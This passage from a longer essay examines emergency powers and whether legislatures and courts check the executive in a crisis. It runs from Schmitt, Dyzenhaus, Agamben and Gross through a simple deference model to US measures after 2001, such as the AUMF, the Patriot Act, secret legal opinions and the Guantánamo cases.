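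The third step, even if true, leaves room for review. Even if a judge could not have deduced from the law that a detention was necessary, the judge can still ask whether the minister had any evidence. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen made the classic reply in 1931, in response to Schmitt's argument that courts could not guard the constitution because constitutional disputes were political. In a chapter for Gerstle and Isaac, the Canadian legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus explains that Kelsen found two of Schmitt's claims incompatible with judging even an ordinary case. Schmitt held that a judge acts as a judge only when applying a definite rule to facts, but he also found a political element in every judicial decision. Kelsen added that no legal principle is more widely accepted than the rule that nobody should judge their own cause, which made the president, whose powers were in question,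 the worst possible guardian.

Having the final say on detentions does not make the reviewing court sovereign in Schmitt's sense. He had unlimited authority in mind, and a court that can only reject a detention cannot raise an army or suspend the criminal code.

His final step is also hard to reconcile with the existence of countries where nobody could successfully suspend the whole law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many Western democracies seem to fit this description, and that it would be implausible to say they have no legal order. It therefore suggests reading Schmitt's claim as one about when law is legitimate, which is harder to refute but also much more contestable. Even Schmitt's sovereign needs the support of a large and powerful part of society for his decision to take effect, so he is less independent than the opening sentence of *Political Theology* makes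 him sound.

### Dyzenhaus's defence of legality

A critic can reject Schmitt's logic and still worry that he was right about what courts do. Dyzenhaus takes this worry seriously in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), where he calls the judicial record in emergencies dismal at worst and ambiguous at best. He distinguishes the rule of law from rule by law, which requires only that a statute permit an official's act. The rule of law also requires the act to respect principles such as fairness and the protection of liberty.

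Dyzenhaus's most telling example comes from apartheid South Africa. In the 1960s the police held the activist Albie Sachs under a law that allowed ninety days' detention for interrogation. Two judges ruled that he should have reading matter, since Parliament could not have meant to punish an unconvicted man. The highest court reversed them in *Rossouw v. Sachs* (1964), reasoning that the law was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees. It followed the approach of the British judges who had ruled against Liversidge. Dyzenhaus argues that the decision encouraged the security forces to think they could torture detainees with impunity. Here the court made matters worse by staying involved, because it certified as lawful what a statute only permitted.

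Dyzenhaus nevertheless thinks that law can do better, and he traces what he calls a "virtuous cycle" in Britain. In *R v. Halliday* (1917) a prisoner named Zadig challenged his detention under a First World War regulation. Only Lord Shaw sided with him, holding that Parliament must use plain words to authorise detention without trial. Before the next war, officials noted this dissent and put the power expressly into the statute. That exposed it to debate, and members of Parliament won the change of wording on which Lord Atkin relied in his dissent in Liversidge's case. Even Viscount Maugham, who was in the majority, said that a special tribunal would have been the proper body to hear an appeal. Parliament created a similar tribunal in 1997, after a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights. Its members see the secret evidence, and a security-cleared lawyer contests it on the suspect's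 behalf.

In this account, several institutions share the work of guarding the law, and a judge who lacks the means to review a decision can say so publicly and return the problem to the legislature. But progress was slow, with eighty years between Lord Shaw's dissent and the tribunal. The new system also has a serious flaw, because the lawyer cannot speak to the suspect after seeing the secret evidence, and several of these lawyers have refused to continue. Nor did the cycle help Zadig or Liversidge, who both lost their cases.

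Dyzenhaus concedes that legality can become an empty form, which Schmitt said it would always be under liberalism, but he denies that this is inevitable. He says avoiding it depends on officials who are committed to doing their jobs honestly and impartially, and admits that without them "all bets are off". Madison had hoped that opposed interests could make up for a shortage of such people.

### Agamben's permanent exception

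Giorgio Agamben, who rejected the idea of constitutional dictatorship as self-contradictory, accepts more of Schmitt's argument than Dyzenhaus does. In *State of Exception* (2005 in English), he agrees that Western legal systems contain a point at which law suspends itself. But Schmitt insisted that the exception still belonged to the legal order because the sovereign's decision kept it there, while Agamben calls it "neither internal nor external to the juridical order" (quoted in *Legalizing Lawlessness*, a 2006 review of the book). In his view, it is a zone in which officials act with the force of law while no law governs them.

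Agamben's second claim is that this zone has become a normal way of governing. Germany is his clearest case. Hitler's government never repealed the decree of 28 February 1933, so the whole Third Reich can be described as a state of exception that lasted twelve years. He extends the point to democracies after September 2001. Strong, in a foreword to *Political Theology*, notes that Agamben compares the position of certain prisoners in the war on terrorism with that of Jews in Nazi camps.

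If Agamben is right, his claim also undermines Schmitt's theory, which requires a difference between the normal situation and the exception for the sovereign to decide on. But the claim is too broad. Britain gave up many of its wartime powers as soon as the fighting in Europe ended, whereas Germany kept its fire decree until the regime collapsed, and a theory of emergency power should distinguish the two cases. Nomi Claire Lazar, in her chapter for Gerstle and Isaac, takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that the United States has never had an exception in Schmitt's political sense, because legislatures or courts have typically judged the executive's actions afterwards, and that constant talk of exceptions may weaken these institutions. Her argument is persuasive about the survival of the legal order as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a prisoner whose case a court hears only after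 the war.

### Gross's proposal: break the law openly

Oren Gross shares part of Agamben's diagnosis. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) argues that emergency measures spread into ordinary law and that in practice "the exception is hardly an exception at all". If legislatures and judges keep stretching the law to cover each emergency, he warns, the changes will last. He therefore thinks it better to leave the rules intact and let officials break them in extreme cases, under strict conditions.

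Under Gross's proposal, an official who believes that only an illegal act can avert a disaster may commit it, but must then openly admit it. The public decides afterwards, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. If it declines, the official may face dismissal, a civil suit or prison. Gross's example is a police officer who tortures a suspect to find a bomb. The ban on torture stays absolute and no judge issues a warrant for it, so the officer acts without knowing whether a pardon or a prosecution will follow. Gross expects this uncertainty to deter all but the most serious cases.

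He finds a partial precedent in the case of George Little, an American naval captain. During an undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's orders also covered ships sailing from them, and Little seized a Danish vessel, the *Flying Fish*, on such a voyage. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that a presidential order could not make the seizure legal, and made Little pay damages. Congress later decided that he should not bear the cost and repaid him. The precedent is only partial because Little was following orders, whereas the proposal concerns officials who knowingly break the law and then admit it. Lincoln's appeal to Congress to ratify his measures of 1861 is closer to the proposal.

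Gross almost entirely accepts Schmitt's premise, quoting *Political Theology* with approval, that general rules presuppose a normal situation and cannot regulate every extreme case in advance. But he rejects the conclusion that no norm applies at all. In Gross's scheme, the official who acts remains subject to the law throughout, and the people, who are sovereign, judge the official's actions afterward.

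Gross's proposal therefore depends on officials being candid and on a public that might really refuse to approve what they did. Jack Goldsmith, who led the office that gives legal advice to the American executive in 2003–2004, doubts that presidents will be candid. As Dyzenhaus reports in Gerstle and Isaac, Goldsmith thinks that modern presidents will not claim a power to act outside the law, because they work in a legal culture in which every action must have a legal basis. They will instead look for a favourable interpretation of the law, and may keep it secret. Gross records the objection that voters nearly always support a popular president's emergency measures, even at the expense of a minority. Congress ratified Lincoln's suspensions of habeas corpus during the Civil War.

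## Why do rival branches defer in an emergency?

In February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from parts of the Pacific coast. The army expelled everyone of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, and the government held them in camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, refused to leave, and a federal court convicted him. In *Korematsu v. United States* (December 1944), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion order by six votes to three. The majority conceded that driving large groups of citizens from their homes was normally inconsistent with American government. But it held that when hostile forces threatened the country's shores, "the power to protect must be commensurate with the threatened danger".

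Justice Robert Jackson, one of the dissenters, supposed that the Court would have refused to enforce such a law if Congress had passed it in peacetime. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) treats his remark as a comparison between the real case and an imaginary one that differs only in the absence of war. If Jackson was right, Korematsu's case is one of deference, like Liversidge's. But on the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the Court ruled that the government could not go on detaining a citizen whose loyalty it accepted. Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes, law professors cited in the paper, explain the difference by how far Congress had authorised each measure. Congress had made it a crime to defy the exclusion orders, but it had not clearly provided for the detention of loyal citizens.

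### Speed, information and public support

The executive usually acts first, so its rivals have to undo its action instead of preventing it. Korematsu defied an order issued in May 1942. The Court ruled on it two and a half years later, when a decision in his favour could have let people return but could not have prevented their removal. Congress has the same difficulty with war. According to *War and Responsibility* (Hulme, 2025), presidents have used force hundreds of times without a vote of approval since Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950. A legislator who objects after the fighting begins has to propose withdrawing soldiers who are already in danger.

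The executive also controls most of the information about the threat. Legislators and judges who doubt an official claim often can't test it, and rejecting it may be a mistake. Fisher recalls in *Presumptive Validity of Executive Emergency Action?* that Lyndon Johnson escalated the Vietnam War on the basis of a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never happened. Congress had voted almost unanimously to support him. In 1984 a federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction after finding that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court about whether the army needed to remove anyone. We can't know how the justices would have voted if they had seen it.

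Voters tend to rally to a president when an enemy attacks or threatens the country. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, by Epstein, Ho and colleagues, lists jumps in approval of twelve points for Roosevelt after Pearl Harbor, thirteen for John Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis and fourteen for George H. W. Bush when Iraq invaded Kuwait. George W. Bush's rating rose from 51% on 7 September 2001 to 86% a week later. In a survey of 603 Americans that autumn, majorities also backed every listed restriction of rights except the indefinite detention of terrorist suspects without charge.

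Approval ratings can explain why elected legislators give way, but they explain less well why federal judges do, since judges keep their posts for life. Some judges may have deferred because they shared the public's feelings. When a lawyer told the Supreme Court that the military draft lacked public support, Chief Justice Edward White called this "a very unpatriotic statement to make". Epstein and colleagues cite this story to show how weak the older evidence was, since scholars had relied on anecdotes and a few famous cases.

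### Blame and party loyalty

An official who blocks an emergency measure may take the blame for the next attack, but can avoid that risk by letting it pass and saying that the decision was the executive's. The people the measure unjustly harms are often foreigners, prisoners or members of an unpopular minority, who have few ways to punish a politician for it.

Direct evidence of this fear is hard to find, since few politicians would admit to it. Hulme studied a related fear, that of being blamed for a war that goes badly. No president since Truman has started a full-scale war without formal authorisation from Congress, although presidents almost always undertake smaller operations without it. Hulme attributes both patterns to the political damage that defeat would cause. Presidents who risk a large war want legislators to share the responsibility, while legislators who favour a small operation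 would rather leave it to the president. Hulme measured the sentiment of tens of thousands of congressional speeches in nearly two hundred crises since 1945, and found that presidents who acted without formal authorisation nearly always had informal support in Congress.

Congress may leave a check unused because it agrees with the president, and its opinion may have influenced him before he acted. Hulme concludes that legislators have more influence over war than most scholars think. That may be right, but speeches made during a crisis can reflect a president's popularity as well as constrain him. Legislators who avoid a vote also make it harder for the public to hold them responsible.

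Party loyalty is another cause of deference. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians mostly defend their party, whereas Madison had assumed that legislators would defend the legislature. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) quotes their claim that the difference between unified and divided party control "rivals in significance, and often dominates, the constitutional distinction between the branches". On this view, a successful challenge to the president hurts members of his own party, so only the opposition has a strong motive to resist him. The House majority that stopped the calendar to protect President Trump's tariffs behaved much as Levinson and Pildes would predict.

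Party loyalty explains less of this deference in the first weeks after an attack. Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate in the autumn of 2001, yet both parties voted overwhelmingly to give a Republican president new powers. The public had rallied behind him, which probably made opposition look politically risky to Democrats too.

### An illustration of the choice to defer

A small decision model with hypothetical numbers can illustrate how a branch might defer even when its check is worth using.

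Suppose the executive wants to use a power at once, and another branch can hold it up for review. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, D the loss from delay if it is, and A the loss from misuse of the power if it is not. On average, using the check costs pD and leaving it unused costs (1 − p)A. Society therefore gains from the check when

(1 − p)A > pD

With p = 0.1, D = 100 and A = 20, the expected loss from misuse is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the expected loss from delay is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the branch should use its check. But the branch may care more about blame than about society's losses. If it bears 20% of the blame for misuse and 80% of the blame for delay, it weighs 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 for misuse against 0.8 × 10 = 8 for delay, so it defers. The executive can also persuade an unbiased branch to defer by convincing it that p is 0.5.

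| Who decides | p | Misuse without the check | Delay with the check | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 0.1 | 18 | 10 | Use the check |
| A branch that mostly bears blame for delay | 0.1 | 3.6 | 8 | Defer |
| An unbiased branch that believes the executive | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | Defer |

Rearranging the inequality shows that deference is right when p is higher than A/(A + D), which here is 20/120, or about 17%. For the branch that mostly bears blame for delay, the same calculation gives 4/84, or about 5%. If the true probability lies between 5% and 17%, this branch defers even though society would gain from the check. The executive doesn't have to exaggerate much, because even an unbiased branch will defer at any estimate above 17%. Faster review would help by reducing the loss from delay. At p = 0.1, even the branch blamed mostly for delay would use its check if that loss fell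 below 45.

The model is too simple in at least two ways. It assumes that either the threat is real or the power is being misused, but the United States was at war with Japan when it expelled citizens who posed no danger. Misuse of that kind is a reason for a check however likely the threat is. The model also assumes that review only delays a good decision, when it might improve it.

### The Supreme Court in wartime

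Epstein and colleagues tested whether war changes how the Supreme Court rules. They collected 3,344 cases on civil rights and liberties from the 1941 to 2001 terms, 23% of which the Court decided during a war. Liberal majorities happened to sit during most of the wars, which would have skewed a simple comparison of war and peace, so the researchers matched wartime cases with peacetime ones that were similar in the Court's ideology, the lower court's ruling, the year, and whether the decision made the front page of the *New York Times*.

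During a war, people who claimed a violation of their rights in cases unrelated to it were about ten percentage points less likely to win, with estimates ranging from 7 to 16 points depending on the method. That is a large effect, since claimants had won about 49% of the time since 1953. The drop was about 13 points in First Amendment cases, which include free speech, 10 in civil rights cases and 8 in criminal procedure cases. The effect was consistent for World War II but very small for Vietnam.

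The government has no secret intelligence to offer in a routine criminal appeal, so judges who favour it more often in such cases during wartime are probably not deferring to its superior information. A change of mood like White's seems a better explanation. Levey (2013) examined the 1994 to 2004 terms and found that the Court became more conservative in civil liberties cases and criminal appeals after September 2001, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms, which is about as long as such a mood might last.

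Epstein and colleagues found no detectable effect in cases that arose from a war, such as those about the draft or the relocation of civilians. They compared cases the Court heard during the war with cases it heard afterward. With only 62 to 134 such cases, depending on the method, they were too confident in writing that they would have found a large effect if one existed. Under their last method, the 95% interval runs from a fall of more than 20 points to a rise of more than 20. So the result doesn't contradict Jackson's view of Korematsu.

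Epstein and colleagues conjecture that the effect is missing because, in war-related cases, the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress authorised the executive's actions. Korematsu and Endo fit this explanation, though the researchers admit they developed it from the same data. If they are right, the Court protects the legislature's role more than it protects the individual, and a prisoner gains little from the Court when Congress has already deferred to the executive.

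### Congress in wartime

The political scientists William Howell, Saul Jackman and Jon Rogowski made a similar comparison for Congress, described in the Brookings Institution event transcript *The Wartime President* (2013). Earlier writers had collected examples of extraordinary presidential actions in wartime without checking how often presidents took such actions in peacetime. Howell and his co-authors estimated how liberal or conservative each member's votes were before and after a war began. For the war in Afghanistan, they split the votes of a single Congress at October 2001 so that they were comparing the same people.

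*War, the Presidency, and Legislative Voting Behavior* (Howell and Rogowski 2013) finds that most members of Congress voted more conservatively, and so closer to President Bush's position, once the war in Afghanistan had begun. Members also moved towards the president at the start of both world wars, but not in Korea or Vietnam. After all of these wars, they moved away from the president again. Congress also passed budgets closer to the president's requests in wartime, most clearly in World War II and after 2001.

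Congress's shift in 2001 was larger on domestic policy than on foreign affairs. Howell and Rogowski's (2013) article for the London School of Economics, *During wartime, Congress is more willing to defer to the president*, describes a large move to the right even on purely domestic bills. As with the Supreme Court, war affected decisions that did not depend on the executive's special knowledge of the enemy.

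They argue that a large war makes legislators think more about the country and less about their districts. A member from Florida may normally judge a trade agreement by what it does for citrus growers. In a major war, the same member gives more weight to its effect on the country, and the president, whom the whole country elects, has a stronger claim to speak about that effect. A threat short of war can also shift legislators' attention this way. Congress had repeatedly rejected Dwight Eisenhower's education reforms, but it accepted them after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellites in 1957. Not every war has this effect. Johnson played down the fighting in Vietnam because he feared that opponents would use its cost as an argument against his domestic programme.

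If this explanation is right, some of what looks like deference is sincere agreement about national priorities, and even brave and well-informed legislators would have little reason to resist. But Sarah Binder, a scholar of Congress who discussed the book at the same event, was not sure that members ever set aside local interests. The bills that came to a vote after September 2001 also differed from earlier ones, which may account for part of the shift.

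### The case for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think rival branches are right to defer. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) opens with a description that even their critic Fisher accepts as largely true: "When national emergencies strike, the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer." Huq (2007) summarises their argument in *Foolish Deference*. Executives make mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, but courts make more, because they know less about security and act more slowly. A government that wants more security must usually give up some liberty, and the executive is better placed to strike the balance. Posner and Vermeule also reject the objections that officials panic and that majorities push the burdens onto minorities.

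Fisher, a specialist in presidential war powers, asks why anyone should presume that the executive's decisions are valid. Truman wrongly believed that China would stay out of the Korean War if he sent troops north, and Bush justified the invasion of Iraq with false claims about weapons. Fisher also finds the two professors inconsistent. They decline to say whether the internment of Japanese Americans was justified, even in hindsight, because they lack the expertise, but they are willing to call a Supreme Court ruling against the executive dubious. His examples prove that presidents make grave errors in emergencies. They don't answer the comparative claim, because they don't show whether courts or legislators would have done better by investigating for themselves.

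Huq argues that an executive full of experts may not use them well, and that the Bush administration used its speed and its control of information to pursue aims it had held before September 2001. Courts can also acquire the knowledge they lack. The United States already has a specialised panel of judges for national security warrants, and the Canadian Supreme Court has described ways for judges to gain experience or call on expert advisers. If Huq is right, courts are bad at security cases partly because they so seldom hear them fully, and deferring to the executive would keep them from improving.

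In *In Case of Emergency*, Holmes (2009) disputes the idea that urgency calls for discretion. While his daughter lay in a coma, two nurses came to prepare a blood transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the chart, then they swapped and did it again. They took the time to do this despite the urgency because people under pressure make avoidable, fatal mistakes. Holmes argues that emergency staff follow rules precisely because they have so little time to think. Rules practised beforehand also help people coordinate and stay calm.

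Defenders of executive discretion can answer that one transfusion is much like another, while a terrorist attack may be unprecedented. Holmes replies that people respond predictably even to new threats. They freeze or panic, focus on one danger and miss another, and are slow to admit mistakes. This is convincing for procedures that take seconds, but much less so for a court hearing that takes months. The two nurses also want the same outcome, so their routine doesn't show rivals restraining each other. It does show that a check can be very quick if people design it before the emergency, which in the model means a small D.

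David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, has argued that even when courts fail to restrain the government in one emergency, they can restrain it in the next, because later governments have to plan around their rulings. The aftermath of Korematsu gives him only limited support. Korematsu himself waited forty years for a court to vacate his conviction. Congress apologised for the internment in 1988 and paid reparations. In 2018 the Supreme Court declared that the Korematsu decision had been gravely wrong from the start, but in the same case it upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries.

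### Too little power as well as too much

Vermeule also responds to critics who believe that frightened legislators give the executive unlimited power. He accepts that executives usually gain power after an attack, but he sees no systematic tendency for them to gain more than a legislature would grant if it weighed the evidence rationally. Opponents of the executive can also exploit fear, haste and the desire for unity, so legislators may delegate too little power in an emergency or too much.

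Three days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress refused Bush's request for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism. It authorised force only against those responsible for the attacks and those who had harboured them. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for the power to detain terrorist suspects for up to ninety days instead of fourteen. It lost the vote in the House of Commons, although Blair's party held a majority there.

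These cases refute the claim that legislators in an emergency grant whatever the executive asks. They are poor evidence that grants of too much power and grants of too little cancel out, because Vermeule chose only three statutes and has no measure of the ideal amount of power. He also concedes that the executives had inflated their requests somewhat to leave room for bargaining, so even a reduced grant may have been too large. In terms of the model, his view is that a branch may bear too much of the blame for misuse as easily as too much of the blame for delay. That is possible, but Bush's approval rating and the autumn 2001 survey suggest that the public is more likely to blame those who delay, at least in the first months after an attack.

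## What happened to American checks after September 2001?

### The authorization of force

President Bush signed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) on 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution is only sixty words long, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The Senate had passed it 98–0 on 14 September. The House passed it 420–1, and Congressional Digest's *Legislative Background on War Authority* names the one opponent as Barbara Lee, a California Democrat.

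Congress dropped the authority Bush had requested to pre-empt any future terrorism. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, later wrote that he also refused a White House request, made minutes before the Senate voted, to insert the words "in the United States and" after "appropriate force", according to Democracy Now!'s *Daschle* (2005). The added words would have given the president war powers at home, possibly against American citizens.

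Daschle disclosed this in December 2005, after newspapers had revealed that the government was wiretapping Americans without warrants. Vice President Dick Cheney was defending the wiretaps as part of what Congress had granted in 2001. In *Congress didn't give Bush right to spy*, Daschle replied that he had helped negotiate the text over two days and that warrantless wiretaps of citizens "never came up". He was an opponent of the administration writing four years later, but the words he says he refused are not in the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) records that the president and his lawyers nevertheless cited the AUMF as authority for surveillance without the approval normally required from a special court.

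### The Patriot Act

On 19 September 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft of what became the Patriot Act and wanted it passed within days. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but the House leadership replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's just before the vote. The final bill was introduced on 23 October. It passed the House the next day by 357 to 66 and the Senate the day after by 98 to 1, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin against. Bush signed it on 26 October, 37 days after Ashcroft's proposal.

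The Patriot Act made it easier for investigators to tap phones, obtain business records and share intelligence with prosecutors. Against the administration's wishes, Congress added a sunset clause, under which sixteen of the surveillance sections would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

Congress also cut back a request for power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without charge. Under the act, the government had to charge such a suspect or begin deportation within seven days. This limit mattered very little, because Congress had not limited the detention powers in older immigration law, and the government used those instead. It arrested 762 foreigners in its investigation of the attacks, and the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2003 that the FBI had taken 80 days on average to clear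 them.

### Secret legal opinions

The Office of Legal Counsel, a small office in the Justice Department, tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. Agencies treat its opinions as binding, and an official who relies on one has little reason to fear prosecution. When an opinion is secret, no court or legislator can dispute it.

On 25 September 2001 John Yoo, a deputy in the office, wrote that no statute could limit the president's judgment about terrorist threats or about how much force to use in response. If he was right, the president already had the powers that Congress had refused to give him eleven days earlier.

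Bush began the surveillance programme on 4 October. It let the National Security Agency intercept international calls and emails with one end in the United States, and collect communications records in bulk, without court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required such orders and made it a crime to wiretap without them. Yoo issued his opinion that the programme was lawful on 2 November, four weeks after it started. He was the only lawyer in his office who knew about the programme. The White House told a few leaders in Congress under orders of secrecy and, from January 2002, the presiding judge of the FISA court. They could hardly check the programme because they could not discuss it with their staff or colleagues.

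On 13 November Bush issued a military order, this time in public, that covered foreigners he had reason to believe were members of al-Qaeda or involved in terrorism. The Defense Department could detain them without trial or try them before military commissions, which are panels of officers with looser rules of evidence than ordinary courts. Under the order's terms, these prisoners could not seek a remedy in any court. Congress had not voted on any of this. In December the Office of Legal Counsel advised that federal judges probably had no power over the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, and the first prisoners arrived there on 11 January 2002.

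The opinions on interrogation came that summer, after Bush decided in February that the minimum standards of the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda prisoners. An opinion of 1 August 2002 held that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. A companion opinion approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the face so that the prisoner feels he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the CIA had held at least 119 prisoners in secret prisons and had subjected 39 of them to such techniques.

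Someone leaked the general opinion to the press in June 2004, soon after photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Jack Goldsmith, who had headed the Office of Legal Counsel since October 2003, withdrew the opinion that month and then resigned. His successors approved the same techniques again in May 2005. Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of prisoners in December 2005. When Bush signed the ban, he added a statement reserving his powers as commander in chief.

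Resistance to the surveillance programme came first from inside the executive. Early in 2004 Goldsmith concluded that part of it had no adequate legal basis. Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the programme. On 10 March two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, and he refused as well. Bush renewed the programme the next day without the Justice Department's approval. Comey and several other officials, including the director of the FBI, then prepared to resign, and Bush responded by suspending the collection of internet records. The suspension lasted about four months, until the FISA court approved the collection in July under a different legal theory.

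### Four Supreme Court cases

The Supreme Court first ruled on these measures on 28 June 2004. Afghan forces had captured Yaser Hamdi in late 2001 and handed him to the Americans, who sent him to Guantánamo and then to a military jail in the United States when they learned he was a citizen. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, five justices agreed that the AUMF authorised his detention. The statute mentions only force, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that holding captured fighters is a basic part of fighting a war. Eight of the nine justices, however, rejected the government's claim that it could hold a citizen without giving him a real chance to dispute the accusation. O'Connor wrote that war "is not a blank check for the President". Hamdi never had the hearing. *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) recounts that the government released him after he agreed to give up his citizenship.

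The Court decided *Rasul v. Bush* the same day. It held, six to three, that the habeas corpus statute let foreigners at Guantánamo challenge their detention in federal court. Shafiq Rasul, the British man named in the case, had returned home in March. The Defense Department responded within ten days by setting up panels of officers to review each prisoner's status. The panels upheld more than 90 percent of the detentions. In December 2005, Congress amended the statute to remove the prisoners' right to habeas corpus.

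*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* concerned Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver, whom the government wanted to try before a military commission. A lower court had stopped the trial before a verdict. On 29 June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled by five to three that the commissions violated both the military's legal code and the Geneva Conventions, and that the AUMF had not authorised them. The Geneva finding also exposed the CIA's interrogators to prosecution, because breaching the conventions' minimum standards was a crime under American law. In September Bush admitted that the agency's secret prisons existed and moved their last fourteen prisoners to Guantánamo.

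Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in *Hamdan* that the president could still ask Congress for the authority he wanted. Bush did, and signed the Military Commissions Act on 17 October, 110 days after the ruling. The Senate passed it by 65 to 34 and the House by 250 to 170. It authorised new commissions, narrowed the crime that had worried the CIA, and barred foreign prisoners from seeking habeas corpus, even in cases already before the courts. An amendment to preserve habeas corpus failed in the Senate by 51 to 48. Epstein and colleagues had conjectured a year earlier that in war cases the Court asks mainly whether Congress authorised what the executive did. *Hamdan* fits this conjecture well, and so does its aftermath, since the prisoners had won their case but were left with fewer rights once Congress acted.

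In *Boumediene v. Bush*, decided on 12 June 2008, the Supreme Court ruled against the president and Congress even though this time they had acted together, in the middle of a war. It held by five to four that the Guantánamo prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas corpus and that Congress had suspended that right unlawfully. Lakhdar Boumediene had been at Guantánamo since January 2002. In November 2008 a federal judge found too little evidence to hold him, and he was released in May 2009.

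The delays were long even where the prisoners eventually won:

| Measure | Start | Decision by a court or Congress that restricted it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps without court orders | October 2001 | FISA court brings them under its orders, January 2007 | 5 years 3 months |
| Military commissions | November 2001 | *Hamdan*, June 2006 | 4 years 7 months |
| Detention of Hamdi | Late 2001 | *Hamdi*, June 2004 | About 2½ years |
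| Guantánamo without access to courts | January 2002 | *Rasul*, June 2004 | 2 years 5 months |
| CIA interrogation techniques | August 2002 | Congress's ban on cruel treatment, December 2005 | 3 years 4 months |
| Denial of habeas corpus by statute | October 2006 | *Boumediene*, June 2008 | 1 year 8 months |

Secrecy explains part of the difference. The base at Guantánamo was public knowledge, so lawyers were able to file Rasul's case within six weeks of the first flights there. Nobody outside the government could sue over the wiretaps until the *New York Times* revealed them in December 2005. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether they were legal. A district judge held in 2006 that they were not, but an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had wiretapped them.

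The dates also don't show how much the rulings achieved. By the time of *Boumediene*, the government had taken about 780 men to Guantánamo and had itself chosen to release some 500 of them. Diplomatic pressure from their home countries hastened some of these releases, and the prospect of having to justify the detentions in court may have done so too, but the two effects are hard to separate. Prisoners won many of the first hearings after *Boumediene*. But from 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington read the evidence much more favourably to the government, and prisoners lost nearly all the later hearings.

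### The 2001 authorization in 2026

The AUMF is still in force. It has no expiry date, and presidents have applied it to a growing list of enemies. In *Congressional Authorization and the War on Terrorism*, Bradley and Goldsmith argued in 2005 that its general words should be read in light of what presidents did in earlier authorised wars and of the international laws of war. Under this reading, the enemy can include groups that join the fight later. In 2014 the Obama administration went further and applied the AUMF to the Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. By 2021, presidents had acted under the AUMF in at least 22 countries, according to a Brown University count cited by Bomboy.

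Scholars disagree about whether Congress stood aside while this happened. Vladeck, in *Bonus 99*, says that it did, leaving the text unchanged and "acquiescing in a rather stunning drift of war powers" to the executive. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, accepts that many members thought in 2001 that they were authorising force only against groups with a real connection to the attacks. But he argues that Congress has since quietly approved and managed the war by other means. Congress had the means to stop it. According to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), conditions on funding forced presidents to change their missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993. By funding the war for two decades, Congress has in some sense agreed to it, but this has also let members avoid voting on whether the war should include each new enemy.

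In December 2025 Congress repealed the authorizations for the 1991 and 2002 wars against Iraq, the first war authorizations it had taken back since 1971, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). The same month Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to repeal the 2001 authorization. Jayapal said this was necessary to rein in President Trump's war powers (The Washington Times, 2025). By September 2026 the bill had made no progress. In *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, Dixon (2026) argues for repeal because successive administrations have stretched the authorization beyond any reasonable reading.

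Repealing the AUMF would probably achieve less now than ten years ago. Goldsmith thinks it is "not terribly important today", partly because the United States holds few prisoners and partly because presidents have developed theories that let them use force on their own constitutional authority. Bomboy notes that Trump did not cite the AUMF for his military action against Iran. The presidents' theories are much closer to what Yoo argued in secret in September 2001 than to what Congress voted for.

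### Section 702

In July 2008, Congress legalised most of what the warrantless wiretapping programme had done. Section 702 of FISA let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with the help of American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. The FISA court instead approved the general rules for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. The agencies also collect what Americans say to foreign targets. Critics have long wanted to require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for an American's communications.

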